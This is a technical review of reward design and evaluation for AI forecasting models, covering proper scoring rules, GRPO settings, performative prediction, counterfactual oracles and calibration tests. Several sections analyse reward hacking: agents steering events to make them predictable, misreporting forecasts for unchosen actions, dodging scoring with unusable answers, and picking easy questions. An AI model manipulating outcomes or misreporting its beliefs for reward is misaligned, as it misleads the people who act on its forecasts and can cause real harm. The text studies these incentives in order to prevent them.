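*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't leak into the training data or the search results. Each evening the system collects about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from 72 websites, such as whether the next day's high in Dallas will be 84–85°F, and keeps 500 that cover a balanced range of subjects. The agents search the web and give probabilities. The system stores their forecasts, looks up the outcomes a day later, calculates the rewards and updates the model. Accuracy, probability scores and calibration improved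 over successive rounds for three open models.

The system leaves out questions whose outcomes it can't find in time. That is harmless if "yes" and "no" outcomes are equally easy to find, but otherwise the reward gives more weight to whichever outcome is easier to find. For example, if the system finds 90% of "yes" outcomes and 60% of "no" outcomes, a forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance gets the highest expected reward by reporting 39%.

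Ye and colleagues get more training from each outcome by asking for forecasts on several dates before the event resolves. Their 1,028 training events provided 3,965 event-date pairs. A model trained on all the pairs had a Brier loss of 0.626, compared with 0.668 for one trained on a single date per event. The improvement was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead and 0.017 for those made within three days of the end. Using more dates gives the model different amounts of evidence about each event, but it doesn't average out the luck in the event's outcome.

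### Sampling an answer instead of stating a number

Some systems read the forecast from the model's probability of choosing an option, and a correctness reward then pushes that probability towards 0% or 100%. A small change to the reward fixes this. If the model samples an option to which it gave probability π, the reward is

(1 if the option is right, 0 if wrong) − π

Suppose the model chooses "yes" 80% of the time when the true chance is 70%. Choosing "yes" earns 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 on average, and choosing "no" earns 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1, so the update makes "no" more likely. If the model chooses "yes" 70% of the time, both choices earn zero on average, and the average update is zero.

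Antunes and colleagues note that this reward has half the gradient of Brier's original reward. The gradient is the direction and size of the change that training makes to the weights. Let πₖ be the probability of option k, and let yₖ be 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The update is the sum, over all options, of (yₖ − πₖ) times the gradient of πₖ. The gradient of Brier's original reward, −Σ(πₖ − yₖ)², is exactly twice that sum. For a yes-or-no question, Brier's original penalty is twice the ordinary Brier loss, so the update equals the full gradient of the ordinary Brier reward.

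The reward trains honest reports only if the software treats π in the reward as a fixed number when computing the update, as reinforcement learning normally does. If the software also differentiates the reward itself, training maximises the average reward, and the best report becomes (2p + 1)/4. For a belief of 70%, that is 60%.

When the correct answers are known and the probability comes directly from the model, supervised training is simpler. The developer differentiates the Brier or log reward and uses the gradient to update the weights, without sampling any options. Suppose the model gives "yes" 80% and "yes" is right. The direct gradient of the Brier reward for that probability is 0.4. Sampling gives 0.25 when the model picks "yes" and 1.0 when it picks "no", which also averages 0.4 but adds noise. Antunes and colleagues recommend the direct method for their models, which classify documents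 such as court notices in a single step. The direct method also doesn't use groups, so the developer doesn't have to decide whether to divide by their spread.

Reinforcement learning is still useful when the developer can see only the result of the chosen option. A lender, for instance, has to approve a loan to find out whether the applicant will repay it. Reinforcement learning is also the natural choice when the model has to search or reason before it forecasts, because a direct gradient can improve the final probability but can't easily improve the model's choice of searches.

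### Penalties for unusable answers

A model sometimes writes no number, or one the scorer can't read. If such an answer scores better than a bad forecast, the model may learn to avoid answering. Suppose an unusable answer earns −0.25 under the Brier reward, the same as a forecast of 50%. A model that says 90% about events with a 50% chance earns −0.41 on average, so it gains by giving unusable answers until it becomes less overconfident. Turtel and colleagues gave these answers −1, the lowest possible Brier reward, in their 2025 training runs and used −0.25 only for evaluation.

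Ye and colleagues prove that a format penalty doesn't change the best forecast, as long as the best forecaster can also follow the format. The proof concerns the end of training, and before then the penalty can interfere with the forecasts if the algorithm divides by the spread of scores within each group. Consider a group with seven forecasts near 80% and one unusable answer that scores −1. The unusable answer scores 0.96 below the others if the event happens and 0.36 below them if it doesn't, and these gaps determine the spread in each case. For a forecaster who believes the event is 70% likely, training then favours a report of 47%, whereas it would favour 90% if the group had no unusable answer.

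Bonuses need more care than format penalties because they can depend on the forecast. The scorer that Turtel and colleagues used could add reward for a good explanation. If such a scorer gives more reward to explanations that argue for high probabilities, the forecaster maximizes its expected reward by reporting a higher probability than it believes. For example, adding 0.1 times the reported probability to the Brier reward makes the best report five percentage points too high.

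Format training can also improve a model's scores by itself, so a developer needs a comparison run that rewards only the format. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) did this with a 7-billion-parameter agent that stated its confidence while working on a task. Format training alone didn't improve the AUROC of the agent's early confidence statements, while one version of the Brier reward raised it by 0.053 over the format-only run. Much of the improvement in calibration came from the agent learning that it usually failed. Its average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the reward, while its success rate was 5.7%.

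### Penalties for drifting from the starting model

A drift penalty helps keep the text readable and training stable. It subtracts from the reward a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the starting one. The penalty also affects forecasts, because the best policy under this combined objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(expected reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

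Suppose the starting model's forecasts for an event with a 70% chance are normally distributed around 90%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. With β = 0.005 and the Brier reward, the best compromise between reward and penalty is centred on 80%, so half of the overconfidence remains. With β = 0.001, the centre is about 73%. The bias is largest when the starting model is consistently wrong, because moving to honest forecasts then incurs a large penalty.

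In 2025, Turtel and colleagues started with a drift penalty coefficient of 0.005 but regularly replaced the reference model with the current one. The penalty then slows training without permanently tying the forecasts to the starting model. Bereket and Leskovec used a coefficient of 0.001, and Ye and colleagues used no drift penalty.

Turning off the division also changes the weight of the drift penalty relative to the advantage. In the two-forecast example, the advantage of the 85% forecast when the event happens shrinks from 1 to 0.02, while the penalty stays the same. A penalty coefficient that worked well with ordinary GRPO may therefore keep the forecasts too close to the starting model's.

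### Settings to check before training

- Turn off division by the group's standard deviation. If the rewards need rescaling, divide them all by one fixed number.
- After turning it off, choose the drift coefficient again, and find out whether the reference model stays fixed or is updated during training.
- Give unusable answers a reward no higher than that of the worst possible forecast, and record how often they occur.
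- Make sure that bonuses for style or explanation don't vary with the stated probability.
- Count independent events, not sampled forecasts, when judging whether there is enough data.
- Compare the shares of "yes" and "no" outcomes that the system fails to find, because leaving out unresolved questions can bias the reward.
- Check that the sampling and training programs assign the same probabilities to the same text, or correct for the difference.
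- If the reward contains the model's own probability, check whether the software treats that probability as fixed.
- Keep a set of later questions for choosing when to stop, and choose by a proper score instead of accuracy.

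## When a forecast or an action can change the outcome

The proof that a scoring rule favours honesty assumes that the forecaster can't affect the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. The assumption is safe for a weatherman, but it may fail for an agent that can send emails or edit files, and for any forecaster whose readers act on the forecasts.

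An honest forecaster who believes an event has probability p expects a Brier reward of −p(1 − p), which is −0.21 at 70% and −0.09 at 90%. An agent that can raise the chance from 70% to 90% therefore gains 0.12, more than the 0.09 it would gain by correcting a 30-point error in its report. Lowering the chance to 10% would gain the same 0.12, because the expected reward is higher for more predictable events, whether they are likely or unlikely to happen.

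Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove this incentive. Under a strictly proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected reward is a convex curve over the event's probability. The curve is never flat, so the forecaster expects more reward at some probabilities than at others. Adding a reward that depends only on the outcome tilts the curve without flattening it. This is harmless if the agent can't affect the event, but if it can, a bonus of 0.5 whenever the event happens gives it a reason to bring the event about. A model that deliberately answers wrongly with 0% confidence exploits the same weakness, since it controls whether its answer is right.

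Training on questions that have already resolved can't directly reward a model for influencing outcomes, because they were settled before it made its forecasts. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) lists ways a model might still come to manipulate events. It might learn to search for the forecast with the highest expected score, or developers might select among models based on their results in use. A model trained only on past events might also keep pursuing high scores after deployment, when its forecasts can affect what happens.

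### Forecasts that people read

Forecasting that can change what it predicts is usually called *performative prediction*, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). A forecast is *self-fulfilling*, or consistent, if the event's probability after people read the forecast equals the probability the forecast stated.

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability of a run on a bank. If the forecast is below 50%, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 30%. If it is 50% or more, many withdraw their money and the chance is 90%. Forecasts of 30% and 90% therefore both match the probability that results from publishing them. The Brier reward averages −0.21 for the 30% forecast and −0.09 for the 90% forecast, so the forecaster maximizes its expected reward by publishing 90%, which makes a run that could ruin the bank much more likely.

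Some events have no consistent forecast. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, the authorities impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which is otherwise certain. Under the Brier reward, the highest-scoring report is exactly 50%, which earns −0.25 and lets the outbreak happen. A forecaster who warns of a 90% probability prevents the outbreak but earns −0.81.

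### How far the best-paid report can be from a consistent one

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that for every strictly proper rule, another report scores higher in some situations that have only one consistent forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions, the highest-scoring report is almost never consistent unless it is at the edge of the scale.

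The Brier reward shows why. Let f(r) be the event's chance after people read the report r. The expected reward is

−f(r) · (1 − f(r)) − (r − f(r))²

At a consistent forecast, the second term is zero, and a small change in r barely affects it. If readers respond to the forecast, the same change can make the event more predictable and improve the first term, so the forecaster gains by moving away from consistency. Let s be the number of points by which the chance moves for each point of change in the forecast. If the best report lies between 0% and 100%, its distance from the resulting chance is

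s × (distance of the report from 50%)

The table applies this to an event whose only consistent forecast is 70%, assuming readers respond in proportion to the forecast. An honest 70% always earns −0.210.

| Influence s | Best-paid report | Chance that follows | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | −0.210 |
| 0.2 | 77% | 71% | −0.207 |
| 0.3 | 85% | 74.5% | −0.201 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 82% | −0.180 |

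Misreporting gains only 0.003 when the influence is 0.2, which random variation in training could easily hide. When the influence is 0.4, the forecaster does best by claiming certainty about an event that has an 82% chance of happening.

The gap is at most 0.5s under the Brier reward and at most about 0.22s under the log reward, which is a reason to prefer the log reward when readers respond to forecasts.

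For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that make the gap as small as the designer likes. The weights in these rules grow exponentially with the reported probability. To keep the gap within one point when s is 0.2, the weight at 90% has to be about 3,000 times the weight at 50%, so a model would learn very little about events near even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that any rule with such a guarantee has similarly uneven weights, and that no rule can give the guarantee for events with three or more outcomes.

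If several probabilities would each be correct once announced, the forecaster can choose among them. A strictly proper rule gives the largest reward for either the highest or the lowest, which may be the worst one for everyone else.

### Training towards a consistent forecast

A training method can avoid rewarding influence by treating outcomes as fixed while it adjusts the forecast. The developer publishes a forecast, observes how often the event happens, fits the next forecast to that frequency, and repeats. If raising the forecast by 10 percentage points makes the event 2 points more likely, and a forecast of 70% leads to the event happening 70% of the time, a model that starts at 50% moves to 66%, then to 69.2%, and approaches 70%.

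If each sampled forecast is published and then scored against the outcome that follows, the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning includes the forecast's effect on the event. Training therefore moves towards the forecast that earns the highest reward once that effect is included.

When several forecasts are consistent, the starting point determines where repeated fitting ends. Oesterheld and colleagues give a bank-run example in which 10%, 60% and 90% are all consistent. Starting below 60% leads to 10%, and starting above it leads to 90%. If the forecaster instead maximised its Brier reward, it would report 100%, and the chance of a run would then be about 95%.

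Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to letting a system choose among consistent answers at all, because a capable system could learn to use that choice to steer events. He proposes reporting a range set by a fixed rule. Under a mild assumption, the range runs from the chance with no forecast to the consistent answer reached by repeated questioning. If the bank had a 40% chance of a run with no forecast and repeated questioning led to 10%, the range would be 10% to 40%. The reader gets a less precise answer, and proper scoring rules for ranges are hard to construct.

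### Forecasts used to choose an action

A forecaster can sometimes avoid self-defeating predictions by giving a separate forecast for each possible action. In the Covid example, the chance of an outbreak is 0% with distancing and 100% without it, and both forecasts stay correct after publication. But only one action happens, so nobody can score the forecast for the other action.

Boeken and colleagues adapt an example of the resulting incentive from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. Project A has a 50% chance of success and project B has a 25% chance, and a company picks whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the company picks A and the expected Brier reward is −0.25. If the forecaster gives A only 20% and B its true 25%, the company picks B and the expected reward rises to −0.19. The false forecast for A doesn't reduce the reward because the company never tries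 A, so that forecast is never scored.

Paying only for improvements on an earlier forecast doesn't solve this. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a 67% chance of making a profit and wind 40%. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 33% chance. If she reports this, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing, because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she also claims wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and she expects to earn 0.11 for correcting the solar forecast.

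Their remedy is to choose the action at random, giving every action a known, positive probability, and to divide the score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose that 95% of the time the company takes the project that looks better, and 5% of the time it takes the other. The forecast for the less likely project is then scored only one time in twenty, but its score is multiplied by 20. On average, the forecaster earns the full score for both forecasts, so lying about A lowers its average score by 0.09.

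The company has to take the worse project 5% of the time, which lowers its average chance of success from 50% to 48.75%. That may be acceptable for advertisements but not for surgery. Making the bad choice rarer makes the rewards more variable, because the reward for an action with a probability of 0.1% has to be multiplied by 1,000. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action, and that training on such rare events requires a lot of data.

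### Paying an adviser in shares

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a client who always follows the expert's recommendation. Paying the expert by Brier score would encourage them to recommend an action that is certain to fail over a promising one with an uncertain result. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a proper reward has to work like giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project, so that the expert earns more when the project does better.

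Suppose a whole share pays 1 if the project succeeds, and the price per share rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the expert buys up to one share. An expert who recommends A, which has a 50% chance of success, buys until the price reaches 0.50. That half share costs 0.125 and pays 0.25 on average, for an expected profit of 0.125. With B, the best purchase is a quarter share, for an expected profit of 0.031. The expert therefore recommends A, and the size of the purchase reveals the 50% estimate.

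For a project that either succeeds or fails, this profit is exactly half the correctness-plus-Brier reward. That reward works on open questions for the same reason, with the model's answer in place of the recommended project.

Shares reveal only the expected value of the recommended action. If one project is certain to earn 10 and another has an even chance of earning 0 or 20, the expert's expected reward is the same for either, so the expert has no extra reason to tell the client which kind it is. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no proper reward can do better in general. Boeken and colleagues offer a partial solution for a client who knows that the actions' expected values differ by at least some minimum. The client can add a proper score for the full forecast, scaled to be too small to outweigh that minimum difference.

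The expert must not be able to bet against the project, since an expert who could profit from failure would have a reason to recommend a bad project. The designer also has to put a value on every outcome, which is often difficult.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody read

A system can remove the reward for influencing outcomes by hiding some forecasts and scoring only those. A random process chooses which forecasts to hide after the model has made them. Readers' reactions then have no effect on the reward, because nobody reads the scored forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a counterfactual oracle because it answers as if nobody will ever read the answer.

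Only the hidden forecasts provide training data, and they are useless to readers. If the system hides one forecast in twenty, it needs twenty forecasts for each scored outcome.

Heitzig objects that the answer describes the wrong world, since anyone reading the forecast is in a world where it has been read. Suppose the newspaper's bank has a 40% chance of a run if no forecast is published. The oracle would report 40%, and publishing that would lower the chance to 30%. But for warnings, the world without the forecast is often the one that matters. The oracle would forecast a Covid outbreak, and the authorities would prevent it. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because someone acted on them.

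### Making forecasters compete

Hudson removes the gain from predictability by paying each forecaster its own score minus the others' average, the same form of payment as Kilgour and Gerchak's. The forecasters give a probability for each action, and the decision-maker uses the most favourable forecast for each one. In the example with projects A and B, suppose one forecaster lies and gives A 20%, while a rival honestly gives it 50%. The company still picks A, and the liar expects to lose 0.09. If both lie and the company picks B, they tie at zero, and either could gain 0.09 by reporting honestly.

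Hudson proves that when the forecasters share the same information, the company picks the best action in every equilibrium and receives honest forecasts for it. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only rules of this zero-sum form can achieve that.

In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, models given ordinary training learned to steer the user towards actions with predictable outcomes. Their forecasts for the other actions became less accurate, and the user's results stopped improving early. With the competitive score, accuracy and the user's results both kept improving. The theorem doesn't cover forecasters with different information, though the simulation included a version of that case.

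GRPO's comparison with the group average has the same form if all the sampled forecasts share one decision and one outcome. But if each sampled agent acts in its own copy of a simulated environment, an agent that makes its own event predictable will score above the average.

Competition can also backfire when a single published number changes the event directly. In the newspaper example, suppose a rival's unpublished forecast is 30%. The forecaster who publishes 90% raises the chance of a run to 90% and beats the rival by 0.36 on average, whereas publishing 30% would only tie.

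### Removing the event's difficulty from the score

The expected Brier loss includes a term, p(1 − p), for the event's own uncertainty. Boeken and colleagues estimate this term from repeated outcomes and subtract it. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% in ten similar cases and the event happens in nine. The squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency is (0.7 − 0.9)² = 0.04. The correction for chance variation is 0.9 × 0.1/9 = 0.01, so the estimated loss is 0.03.

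This loss averages zero for any consistent forecast, whether the event's chance is 70% or 90%, so the forecaster gains nothing by making the event more predictable. The method needs at least two outcomes under the same conditions, so it could suit daily traffic forecasts but not a single election.

### Keeping the forecaster from acting

The most direct remedy is to take away any of the agent's tools that could affect the event. An agent that forecasts whether a software release will be on time can read the project's files, but it shouldn't be able to edit them. The developer then needs a separate system or person to do the work.

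Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, extend this separation to training. Their proposed predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and no update depends on what happened after someone used its forecasts, so it can't learn from live outcomes that those forecasts affected. Separate, visible code takes any actions, and the predictor estimates the harm each might cause. They prove that training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor, assuming that such predictors are rare to begin with and that training doesn't favour them. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse.

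### Letting the agent choose its questions

An agent that can't affect any event can still raise its score by choosing predictable events to forecast, just as a forecaster ranked by average score can. The plain Brier reward is never above 0, so an agent that gets 0 for skipping should skip every uncertain question. Adding 1 to each reward makes answering worthwhile, but the easiest questions still give the highest expected reward.

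Subtracting the score of a baseline forecast can fix this. An honest forecaster's expected reward is then the squared difference between its belief and the baseline. The table shows expected rewards for three questions.

| Agent's belief | Informed baseline | 1 minus Brier loss | Gain over a constant 50% | Gain over the informed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 0.990 | 0.240 | 0.0001 |
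| 70% | 60% | 0.790 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.750 | 0 | 0.040 |

Scoring forecasts against a constant baseline of 50% still favours the easy question, while scoring them against an informed baseline, such as a market price, favours the question on which the agent adds the most information.

The baseline has to be up to date and outside the agent's control. If it is out of date, the agent can earn easy rewards by finding questions whose answers became obvious after someone recorded the baseline. In GRPO, the designer should subtract each question's baseline before comparing the samples, because the group average can't correct for difficulty when the samples answer different questions. Assigning the questions instead of letting the agent choose them avoids the problem altogether.

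## Checking whether the trained model reports honestly

A model can still misreport after careful training with a proper reward, so the developer has to test it on events not used in training. The simplest test is a *reliability diagram*, which plots how often events happened against the probabilities the model stated. The developer sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 70–80%, and draws one point per bin. A calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal.

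*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) plots confidence against observed frequency for Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small forecasting model that answers open-ended news questions and states its confidence. Below 50%, the model's confidence was close to the observed frequency. But answers given with about 93% confidence were right only 70% of the time, and answers given with 75% confidence were right only 44% of the time. The calibration error of 0.093 would not, by itself, have shown where on the scale the model was overconfident.

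Chance also moves the points. If a model says 80% on 100 independent questions, the observed frequency has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points, so anything from 72% to 88% is compatible with perfect calibration. Calibration error ignores the direction of each gap, so chance raises it. With ten equally full bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected error of about 0.03 on 1,000 questions and 0.10 on 100. A developer can estimate the error expected from chance alone by simulating outcomes from the model's stated probabilities.

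Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. If a model assigns 70% to election outcomes that have an 80% chance, and equally often to court rulings that have a 60% chance, the reliability diagram looks perfect, so it helps to draw one for each subject. Eternis-Forecaster's calibration error rose to 0.178 on a set of questions from Al Jazeera.

### Splitting the Brier loss

A constant forecast at the base rate, such as always saying 28.5%, also passes the diagram. Murphy's decomposition separates this kind of success from useful forecasting:

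Brier loss = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

*Uncertainty* is b(1 − b), where b is the share of events that happened. *Reliability* is the average squared gap between each report and the frequency observed for that report. Lower is better, despite the name. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between those frequencies and b, and higher is better. The sum is exact when all forecasts in a bin are the same.

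Suppose a model forecasts 10% on 60% of its questions and 80% on the other 40%. The event happens 15% of the time in the first group and 60% of the time in the second.

| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Reliability | Resolution | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 33%, the base rate | 0.2211 | 0 | 0 | 0.2211 |
| The model | 0.2211 | 0.0175 | 0.0486 | 0.1900 |
| The model, corrected to 15% and 60% | 0.2211 | 0 | 0.0486 | 0.1725 |

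In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) analyse a simple way to make this correction, which is to replace each reported probability with how often events given that same probability have happened in the past. In the long run this removes the reliability term, but the resolution still has to come from the model.

### What calibration guarantees

Under any proper rule, the loss splits into a calibration part and a part that depends on how well the reports sort the events. Foster and Hart also prove that if the calibration part approaches zero under the Brier rule, it does so under every bounded proper rule.

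The calibration part matters to users because it equals the amount they could have gained by responding differently to the same reports. Suppose users can pay to prevent a $1 loss, and do so whenever the reported probability of the loss exceeds the price in dollars. If all forecasts in a bin report the same probability, trusting the reports costs these users at most the calibration error per decision on average, compared with the best fixed response to each report. An error of 0.04 costs them an average of at most 4 cents per decision for each dollar at stake.

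The guarantee does not cover the log rule. A model that assigns 0% to events that happen 1% of the time has a reliability term of 0.0001 but an infinite log loss.

Calibration also doesn't determine which forecaster is better. In an example from Foster and Hart, five of ten events happen. One forecaster says 20% five times and 80% five times. Another says 50% six times and correctly says 0% or 100% for the other four events. Both are perfectly calibrated. The second has the lower Brier loss, 0.15 against 0.16, but the first scores slightly better under the spherical scoring rule.

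Calibration doesn't require knowledge of the events being forecast. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes by choosing probabilities based only on past forecasts and outcomes.

### Comparing with ignorance and with the market

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, built a test that replays 230 Polymarket events from March to June 2026. The 12 models forecast each event on several dates, using a search tool that returned only news dated up to that day. Besides accuracy and Brier loss on the 0-to-2 scale, the researchers measured the log-score advantage over the market:

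log(model's probability for the actual outcome) − log(market's probability for it)

The table shows some results for models that could search but kept no notes between dates.

| Forecaster | Brier loss | Accuracy | Log-score advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.498 | 64.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.554 | 56.4% | −0.138 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.564 | 57.7% | −0.186 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.699 | 42.0% | −0.594 |
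| Equal probabilities | 0.771 | 22.9% | not given |

An advantage of −0.138 means GPT-5.6 Sol typically gave the actual outcome about 13% less probability than the market did. GPT-5.5 was more accurate but gave worse probabilities. All 12 models did worse than the market, whose prices may have reflected information missing from the news archive.

The measure raises any outcome probability below 0.1% to 0.1%, the kind of floor that would make it improper as a training reward.

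Comparing a model with a baseline that gives every option the same probability can put a large improvement in perspective. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model on records of a larger model's research, which cut its Brier loss from 0.924 to 0.749 (95% interval for the improvement: 0.139 to 0.214). However, the fine-tuned model's loss was only 0.022 lower than the baseline's.

The choice of events also affects the comparison. Ye and colleagues dropped events where the market gave the eventual outcome an average probability above about 95%, but kept events where it was equally confident and wrong. This makes confident market prices look less reliable than they are, and it would do the same to an honest model.

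### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening, and one model forecasts 70% while another forecasts 60%. Their expected Brier losses differ by 0.01. If both models forecast the same questions, the developer can subtract one loss from the other on each question, which removes much of the luck. The expected difference then equals two standard errors after about 340 questions, compared with about 1,700 per model if they forecast different questions. With 340 shared questions, the observed difference would still fall short of two standard errors about half the time. An 80% chance of a significant result takes about 660 shared questions.

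Pairing can also show why a score improved. When GPT-5.6 Sol could carry notes from one date to the next, its Brier loss in the Forecast-Dojo test fell from 0.554 to 0.546, but its share of unusable answers also fell, from 4.5% to 0.5%. Where both versions gave a usable forecast, the version with notes had a loss 0.001 higher.

These question counts assume independent events. If 1,000 contracts come from 100 elections, and score differences within an election have a correlation of 0.5, the contracts provide about as much information as 180 independent ones. Ye and colleagues therefore calculate intervals by resampling whole events, with all their dates and repeated forecasts. A developer should resample larger groups when several events depend on the same war or election.

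The developer also has to repeat the training, because a gap of a few thousandths between two single runs is weak evidence that one reward is better. When Turtel and colleagues repeated their training, the Brier reward's small lead over the log reward disappeared.

### Betting contests between models

If models revise their forecasts as an event unfolds, a simple average counts every revision equally. Beuoy tests an alternative in which two models place Kelly bets against each other and adjust them after each revision. The model with more money at the end wins.

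Beuoy simulated a game in which the first team to 100 points wins, provided it leads by two. One model uses a team's true chance of winning each point, and the other uses a wrong value. Both update the team's chance of winning the game after every point. He tried 110 pairs of true and wrong values between 45% and 55%, ran 1,000 simulations for each pair, and counted the pairs for which each method identified the correct model more often.

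| Games played | Kelly contest better | Tie | Average log or Brier loss better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 14 | 46 |
| 5 | 98 | 1 | 11 |
| 25 | 76 | 31 | 3 |
| 50 | 61 | 47 | 2 |

The table doesn't show how often each method was right. Ties probably became more common because every method usually found the correct model after many games.

The contest's advantage depends on the wrong model's mistake. When the wrong model overreacted to the last ten points, the contest picked the correct model after one game in 96.0% of simulations, compared with 80.2% for Brier loss and 73.1% for log loss. When the true chance per point was 53% and the wrong model used 50%, the contest did worse than the two losses, picking the correct model in 76.3% of simulations, compared with 80.5% for each loss.

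The contest can help only when models revise their forecasts, because with one forecast per event, the richer model always has the better total log reward.

Real comparisons also rarely include a model that is exactly right, whereas the simulation always does. The contest can also reward updating a forecast before a rival does, whatever the outcome. In Beuoy's example, Alice reaches each new forecast before Bob and wins $9.45 of his $50. Their bets are settled because their final forecasts agree, so she would keep the money even if both were wrong about the game.

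### Whether the report matches the belief

Developers can use outcomes to test a model's reports, but not to test whether those reports match its beliefs. A model that discards some of its information can still be calibrated, and an honest model can be miscalibrated. Discarding information lowers the resolution of the forecasts, but the developer can't detect the loss without knowing what the model could have reported. Other checks can find signs of misreporting, though none measures belief directly.

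One check is to ask the model the same question several times. If it gives 40%, 60% and 80% on the same evidence, at most one of those reports can be honest. But agents that search separately can honestly disagree, and identical answers can share an error. Sarfati and colleagues sampled Eternis-Forecaster's answers at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the text is. As the temperature rose, the average share of samples giving a question's most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while stated confidence stayed near 50%. Accuracy also stayed near 37%, so it was appropriate for confidence to stay constant, but it was 13 points too high throughout.

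Another check is to ask for the probabilities of an event and its negation in separate conversations. Answers of 70% and 45% can't both be honest, because they add up to 115%. The second answer implies a 55% probability for the event. Reporting 62.5%, the average of 70% and 55%, would give a Brier loss 0.0056 lower than the average loss of those two forecasts, whether or not the event happens. A model that always says 50% would pass this check, and Xu et al. treat consistency as a necessary condition at most, though they cite evidence that inconsistent forecasters also tend to make larger errors.

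The developer can also change the stated stakes. If a user says that missing an illness would be ten times worse than a false alarm, the model's advice may change, but its probability should stay the same. A model that moves from 5% to 34% is behaving as if its reward counted the illness ten times as much. In open-rubric tests, a larger penalty should change whether the model answers, but not its confidence. These checks require that the stakes not be evidence about the outcome. For example, a question about flood insurance might suggest that the user lives beside a river. Telling the model that the stakes were drawn at random avoids this problem.

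The model's written reasoning is not a fully reliable guide to what influenced its forecast. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from Eternis-Forecaster's prompts. In 460 of 1,303 cases, this changed the stated probability by more than 5 points. In 107 of those 460 cases, the written reasoning changed no more than it would between ordinary samples.

They also trained a probe to predict from the model's internal state whether its answer was right. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, less than half that of the stated confidence. But the probe was trained on outcomes, which showed how often the model was right, so its lower error may not mean that the internal state held information missing from the stated confidence. Rescaling the stated confidence using the same outcomes might have worked as well. The AUROC was about 0.76 for both, so the probe was no better at telling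 right answers from wrong ones.

A higher AUROC for the probe would be better evidence of information missing from the reports, because AUROC depends only on how the reports are ranked, and rescaling can't change that. For GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, the probe scored 0.783 and the stated confidence 0.691. The probe kept a clear advantage after the researchers removed responses whose reasoning had already revealed a probability. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's advantage after a similar check could have been due to chance.

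Token probabilities don't establish whether a model reports honestly either. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) found only small and inconsistent differences between stated confidence and confidence computed from token probabilities. The computed confidence also depended heavily on prompt length and sampling settings.

Comparing reward training with a separately trained calibrator can show whether the reward training was worthwhile. Xu et al. call for comparisons that give both methods the same data, model and amount of computation, because a simple correction might produce the same improvement. The RLCR experiments included a partial test of this kind, using classifiers. But a calibrator that takes the question as input may use information the forecaster doesn't have, so its success doesn't prove that the forecaster's reported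 probabilities left out information it had.

### Leaks that imitate skill

All tests against outcomes assume that the model didn't already have the answer. Developers often check whether answers leaked into the training data by comparing scores before and after the model's training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check can fail badly. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier loss relative to a human crowd. A model's training data is more informative about events soon after its cutoff, which can produce the same pattern of scores as leakage.

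Even a partial leak can greatly improve a score. If the honest forecast is 40% and the event happens, the Brier loss is 0.36. A vague memory of the outcome that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, cuts the loss by three quarters, to 0.09.

Zhang and Stadie offer two better checks. The first looks for a sudden jump in losses at the model's training cutoff. Genuine forecasting skill should change gradually there, so a jump suggests memorised answers, though it measures only the leakage close to the cutoff. The second compares how the model's losses change over time with those of a control model that has an earlier cutoff. If the control is too weak to benefit from recent news, the leak looks larger than it is. Testing only on questions that resolve after the cutoff avoids memorised outcomes altogether.

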